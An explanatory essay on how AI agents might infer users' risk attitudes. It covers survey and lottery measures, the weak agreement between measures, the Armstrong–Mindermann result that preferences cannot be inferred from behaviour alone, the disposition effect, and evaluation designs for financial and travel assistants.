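Holt and Laury fitted a utility function in which relative risk aversion rises with the payoff. With their estimates, it is about 0.3 at $2 and 1.2 at $180. The same formula would give about 58 at $50,000, which is implausibly high, so a learner can't use it to predict how someone would risk their life savings from their choices between small gambles.

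The large cash gambles came after the hypothetical ones, so the order might have affected the results. In a follow-up, Holt and Laury collected new data without this ordering and again found that people were more cautious when the stakes were real. Some later experiments have found no clear difference between real and hypothetical payments. Even so, an agent that asks its user to imagine gambling with $50,000 may underestimate how cautious the user would be with real money.

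### Asking people how willing they are to take risks

A much simpler method is to ask people how willing they are to take risks, from 0 to 10. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 people in Germany this question and compared the answers with other survey questions and with experiments. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, the answers were a fairly reliable guide to people's general willingness to take risks. People's reports of smoking, traffic offences, sports and choice of occupation also predicted their self-ratings and how much risk they took in experiments with real payoffs.

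Dohmen's team also asked people to imagine winning €100,000 and being able to invest some of it in an asset equally likely to double or halve in two years. Someone who considers only the winnings would ideally invest about €50,000 with a γ of 1 and €24,000 with a γ of 2. The answer therefore gives a rough estimate of γ, whereas a rating of 6 out of 10 doesn't correspond to any particular γ.

People's ratings also differed between areas of life such as driving, health and money. The correlations between areas were about 0.5, and a single underlying factor explained about 60 per cent of the variation. Someone who calls herself a risk-taker is thus more likely than average to take financial risks, but she may be describing her behaviour in another area, such as skiing.

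### Why one task predicts another so poorly

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin a day of tests that produced 39 measures of risk taking. Some were ratings of willingness to take risks, some were reports of habits such as smoking and gambling, and nine came from behavioural tasks, most of them with real payments. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, later combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people. The average correlations were:

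| Measures compared | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings with other ratings | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Reported habits with other habits | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural tasks with other tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Ratings with behavioural tasks | 0.06 | About 0.1 or less |

With a correlation of 0.08, one task accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in another. When Frey and colleagues ranked participants by their average position across the behavioural tasks, the spread of ranks was almost what random rankings would produce. In *The risk elicitation puzzle* (2017), Pedroni, Frey and colleagues also question whether any single task gives a valid measure.

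Noise is part of the problem. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, at 0.61 for ratings and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. If errors are independent, averaging five repetitions of a task would raise its reliability to about 0.63. A trading record with hundreds of active choices could therefore be much more reliable than one short task.

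But noise doesn't explain most of the disagreement. If the correlation between ratings and tasks is 0.1, correcting it for those two reliabilities raises it only to about 0.26. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that differences in reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well measures agreed. The measures seem to capture partly different things, one of which may be skill with numbers. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that cognitive ability had a small, consistent link with ratings, while its link with behaviour varied widely from task to task. A person who struggles with percentages might look cautious in one task and bold in another.

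Frey and colleagues found a general factor of risk preference, similar to the general factor in intelligence research. It accounted for 61 per cent of the variation their model explained, but only about 19 per cent of the total, because the model explained just 31 per cent of the total. Almost none of that share came from the behavioural tasks. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that the factor was very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between two sessions six months apart among 109 people. Some of this stability may reflect people's stable views of themselves.

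### Choices outside the laboratory

These results don't transfer directly to trading records. A laboratory task gives everyone the same options and known odds, but the stakes are small and the situation is unfamiliar. Purchases and trades involve real stakes and familiar options, but they also reflect people's beliefs, defaults and opportunities. Bagaïni and colleagues illustrate the role of opportunity with risky driving, which is easier for people who own a car.

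In 2012, Liran Einav and colleagues examined whether people's real choices are consistent with each other. They studied employees of the aluminium company Alcoa who had chosen five kinds of insurance through their employer and decided how to invest their retirement savings. Employees who bought more cover of one kind tended to buy more of the others, which suggests a common attitude to risk across them. The link between insurance and retirement investments was considerably weaker. In the researchers' model, at most about 30 per cent of employees chose consistently across all six decisions.

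*Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* cites this study as evidence that people's choices in different settings can imply incompatible levels of risk aversion. The paper itself assumes that each household has one stable risk attitude, but only across two similar kinds of car insurance. An agent should be similarly careful about generalizing. A γ inferred from someone's choices of stock funds probably helps predict their choices of bond funds, but is less useful for predicting their insurance choices and tells us very little about how early they would leave for the airport.

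### Preferences and mistakes

Even a γ that stayed the same in every setting might not be what the woman wants an agent to act on. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person as a pair. The reward function R stands for what the person wants, and the planner p turns R into behaviour, including any mistakes. A learner sees only the resulting behaviour:

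π = p(R)

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner (a rule for turning rewards into choices) produces that behaviour from that reward function. A man who takes a sure $50 over a gamble may want money and choose well. He may also want to lose money and always choose the worst option by his own standards. Or he may have no preferences and be built to take the $50. All three accounts predict the same choices.

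Choosing the simplest account would not reliably select the first one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Turning the first account into the second takes only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner, so the two programs are almost equally long. The third can be shorter than any realistic account of a person, which would have to specify many biases and how strong each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the first two programs are almost equally long in any computer language that can express a few basic operations briefly, but they only argue that the third can be shorter than a realistic account.

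Further observation cannot resolve this problem, because the person's behaviour in every situation is already known. This differs from the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where watching someone in enough different environments can identify the reward.

With money, the mild assumption that people generally prefer more to less rules out the strangest accounts. More ordinary mistakes are harder to rule out. Suppose stocks return 4 per cent a year more than the safe account with a volatility of 20 per cent, and the woman holds half her savings in stocks. She may have a γ of 2 and see the risks correctly, or she may have a γ of 1 and believe that the variance of stock returns is twice its true value. Under the share rule, these two women hold the same portfolio whatever the values of μ and σ. An agent that sees the risks correctly should hold 50 per cent in stocks for the first woman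 and 100 per cent for the second. Treating the second like the first costs her the equivalent of 0.5 per cent a year, and the opposite error costs the first woman 1 per cent.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable decision. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because we often agree about when someone has made a mistake.

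One kind of normative assumption is about the form errors take. The softmax rule and the simulated robo-adviser both assume that errors are random. Some researchers instead include a specific bias in the model, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and infer its strength together with the person's preferences. This works only for biases the researchers have thought of, and even a well-known bias can be hard to quantify. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

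Another approach gives more weight to choices people make under good conditions. The agent could show the woman how much stocks have typically risen and fallen, then ask her to choose again. If she moves all her savings into stocks, her earlier caution probably came from misjudging volatility. If she still puts half in stocks, γ = 2 looks more plausible. Someone still has to decide which conditions are good, and people don't always settle on one answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued that one answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational, and some participants then changed their minds.

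The agent can also ask her whether she endorses her past choices. Her answer is also behaviour, so the agent has to assume that she is mostly sincere and understands the question. The order of questions can also change what people say about their values. Still, assuming that she can recognise some of her mistakes is much weaker than assuming that all her trades were right. The theorem shows that a learner needs assumptions, but it gives no reason to prefer strong ones to weak ones.

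### Selling winners and holding losers

Many investors sell stocks that have risen and keep those that have fallen, a habit known as the disposition effect. One of the 80 investors in the virtual trading study showed signs of it. The habit is a useful test of whether an inferred risk attitude describes the person, because it could come from a preference, a belief or a mistake.

Suppose a man bought two stocks at $100 each. One is now worth $120 and the other $80, and next month each is equally likely to rise or fall by $20. If he cares only about his final wealth, what he paid makes no difference, apart from tax. In prospect theory, it does. Suppose he values a gain at its square root and a loss at minus twice the square root of its size:

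| Stock | Value of selling now | Value of keeping it a month |
|---|---|---|
| Winner, up $20 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Loser, down $20 | −8.9 | −6.3 |

An investor may sell a winning stock to lock in the gain and keep a losing one for a chance to break even. But he could do the same because he expects prices to return to their old level, or because he can't face admitting a mistake. If he sells only part of the winner, he may be returning to his usual share in stocks, as the rule of keeping a fixed share recommends.

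Copying his habit of selling winners and keeping losers can cost him money. If he pays 15 per cent tax on gains and can deduct losses, selling a share of the winner costs him $3 in tax, while selling a share of the loser saves him $3. Terrance Odean's 1998 study of 10,000 accounts at an American discount broker also found that the winners people sold did better over the following year than the losers they kept.

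Building the habit into his utility function may be worse than copying it, because the agent would extend it to new situations. With the values above, a gamble with equal chances of losing $40 or nothing is as good to him as a sure loss of $10, although the gamble loses $20 on average. An agent that followed this function would make bad bets whenever his account was down, including bets he has never made himself. People also may not like risk this much when they face losses. In experiments by Laury, more than half of the people who were risk averse about gains were risk seeking about losses when the payments were hypothetical. With real cash, this pattern was much weaker, and most commonly people were risk averse about both.

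Correcting the habit without telling him is also dangerous, because he may have a good reason to keep the losing stock, or may care about not realising a loss even after he understands what it costs. The agent could ask whether he would buy the stock today at $80 if he didn't own it. If he says yes, he is probably acting on a forecast, which the agent should record as a belief and leave out of γ. If he says no, the agent can show him the tax and the alternatives, and offer to sell. If he still wants to keep the stock, the agent has a reason to respect the habit, but only for stocks he already owns, since he hasn't asked it to gamble when he is behind.

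I would therefore be wrong to treat this habit as evidence of low risk aversion.

### Stated rules that contradict observed patterns

Sometimes the user has already called the behaviour a mistake. Sawant's April 2026 position paper, *High-Stakes Personalization*, describes InvestMate, a portfolio assistant built on a language model. In one example, an investor has a rule against buying more of a stock while its price is plunging, but does so when markets are volatile. InvestMate stores both the rule and the pattern without trying to merge them into one preference. A single fitted γ would average the two and describe neither correctly.

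The system also records why the investor bought each stock and which events would confirm that reason or prove it wrong. It checks the news against this record every day and warns the investor when their actions contradict it, for example when they keep a stock after an event that proves their reason wrong. The agent can then judge mistakes by a standard the investor set in advance. If the man with the losing stock wrote that he would sell if the company lost its largest customer, and it has, his rule is a reason to think that keeping the stock is a mistake.

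When the investor sells, InvestMate grades the decision from A to F on the quality of the process, ignoring whether it made money. This is sensible because a single profit or loss depends heavily on luck. But the grade relies on a judgement about what makes a process sound, which is another normative assumption.

Sawant reports that a warning about the pattern once tempered an impulsive purchase during a period of geopolitical tension. The paper has no controlled comparison, so we can't conclude from it whether such warnings usually help. A stated rule also doesn't always deserve priority over behaviour. People adopt rules because they sound prudent, and an investor who has broken one twenty times without regret may not really hold it. Sawant leaves open when an assistant should defer and when it should push back. But the paper cites a study in which users preferred advisers with extroverted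 personas even when those advisers gave worse advice, so user satisfaction is a poor way to decide.

### Broad classes or a fitted γ

Clatterbuck and colleagues predict that matching users to ready-made risk classes may work better than learning alone. They propose that users rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and that the system use the rating to put them into one of five classes. A travel agent might then have someone who answers 0 or 1 arrive six hours before an international flight, someone in the middle three hours, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour. The agent can then adjust to the user's behaviour in one area, such as travel, without applying the adjustment to another, such as investing.

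The main reason given for using a broad class is that the data that finer methods would use is poor. Different ways of asking about gambles give different estimates of γ and even rank the same people differently, so a detailed model fitted to such data may mostly fit noise. A broad class also requires little input from the user and lets developers rule out reckless settings.

This proposal has some support, because a portfolio chosen for a broad class can lose a person less than one based on a wrong estimate of their own γ. Suppose everyone in the middle class gets a portfolio suited to γ = 3, and stocks return 4 per cent more than the safe account with a volatility of 20 per cent. A member whose true γ is 1.5 or 6 loses the equivalent of about 0.33 per cent a year. If a learner instead treats a default as a choice and infers a γ of 19 for someone whose γ is 2.54, that person loses about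 0.59 per cent a year.

The strongest case against the proposal uses the same evidence. Most of the inconsistency that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe comes from hypothetical gambles, and they consider actual behaviour a more valid guide. Ratings are stable, but they can still be poor predictors of what someone does with money, and they agree only weakly with behavioural tasks. An answer of 5 also doesn't determine which portfolio suits the person, so someone has to decide that. A good record of active choices, including the rejected options, could show that one person in the middle class should hold twice as much in stocks as another.

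Guessing the class from a description of the user would be worse than asking. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) had two small language models classify 400 invented investors. One model labelled 94.5 per cent of the women risk averse, but 24.5 per cent of the men. When the models chose between gambles and sure amounts on behalf of the same investors, the differences between men and women almost disappeared. The researchers then used such labels to train models to match each investor's risk attitude. The training could reinforce a stereotype, because it used no real person's choices.

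A learner can combine the two approaches by using the class as its starting belief about γ and letting active choices move the estimate, slowly at first. Clatterbuck and colleagues favour a similar mixture, so their disagreement is with systems that learn from behaviour alone. Nobody seems to have compared these approaches directly on real investors. Bagaïni and colleagues note that few studies test how well any measure of risk preference predicts real outcomes, and suggest stock portfolios as one outcome to try.

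### A test on unfamiliar options

For such a comparison, researchers would hide some of each person's choices from the learner and test how well it predicts them. The hidden choices should involve kinds of options that don't appear in that person's training data. If the researchers hid choices at random, many would be nearly identical to ones in the training data, and a clone could do well by repeating the person's earlier choices.

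Suppose the woman's record shows only how she split her money between a stock fund and a safe account, and the learner has inferred a γ of 2. Her bank now offers two ways to invest all her savings for a year. One pays a guaranteed 2 per cent, and the other has equal chances of gaining 30 per cent or losing 15 per cent.

| Predictor | What it knows about her | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred utility function | γ = 2 | She takes the risk, which is worth a sure 2.8% to her |
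| Clone | Her past actions | Depends on how its rule extrapolates |
| Self-report class | She answered 5 out of 10, so γ = 3 | She takes the 2%, because the risk is worth only 0.6% to her |
| Population average | Nothing | The same odds as for other customers |

The clone should be strong and should receive the list of options and their features. Each predictor should give probabilities, so the researchers can score it by the log-likelihood of what people chose. One choice is little evidence, so the test needs many people and many kinds of options. The test should leave out defaults. The agent shouldn't advise people on the hidden choices, because it would then partly be predicting its own influence.

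If people make the same choice about 80 per cent of the time when they see a pair of gambles twice, and their errors are independent, even a predictor that knew their preferences exactly would be right only about 89 per cent of the time. A learner that can't beat the population average has found nothing useful about the individual. If it beats the average but not the self-report class, asking the user one question would have worked as well as analysing years of trading data. If the clone predicts as well as the learner, the utility function's extra assumptions are not justified.

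Options with stated odds can also expose some mistakes. The woman who has a γ of 1 but thinks the variance of stocks is twice what it is trades exactly like someone with a γ of 2. If the bank raises the certain return to 4 per cent, the woman with a γ of 2 will take it, but the woman with a γ of 1 will still take the risky product, provided she believes the stated odds, because it is worth as much to her as a certain return of about 5.1 per cent.

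If she exaggerated every risk in just the way that mimics γ = 2, no choice would reveal it. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* calls explanations that predict the same choices "prediction-identical". Which one is true still matters a great deal to an agent that has to decide whether to copy her caution or talk her out of it. The agent can show her in dollars what each portfolio might gain or lose and ask which one she wants.
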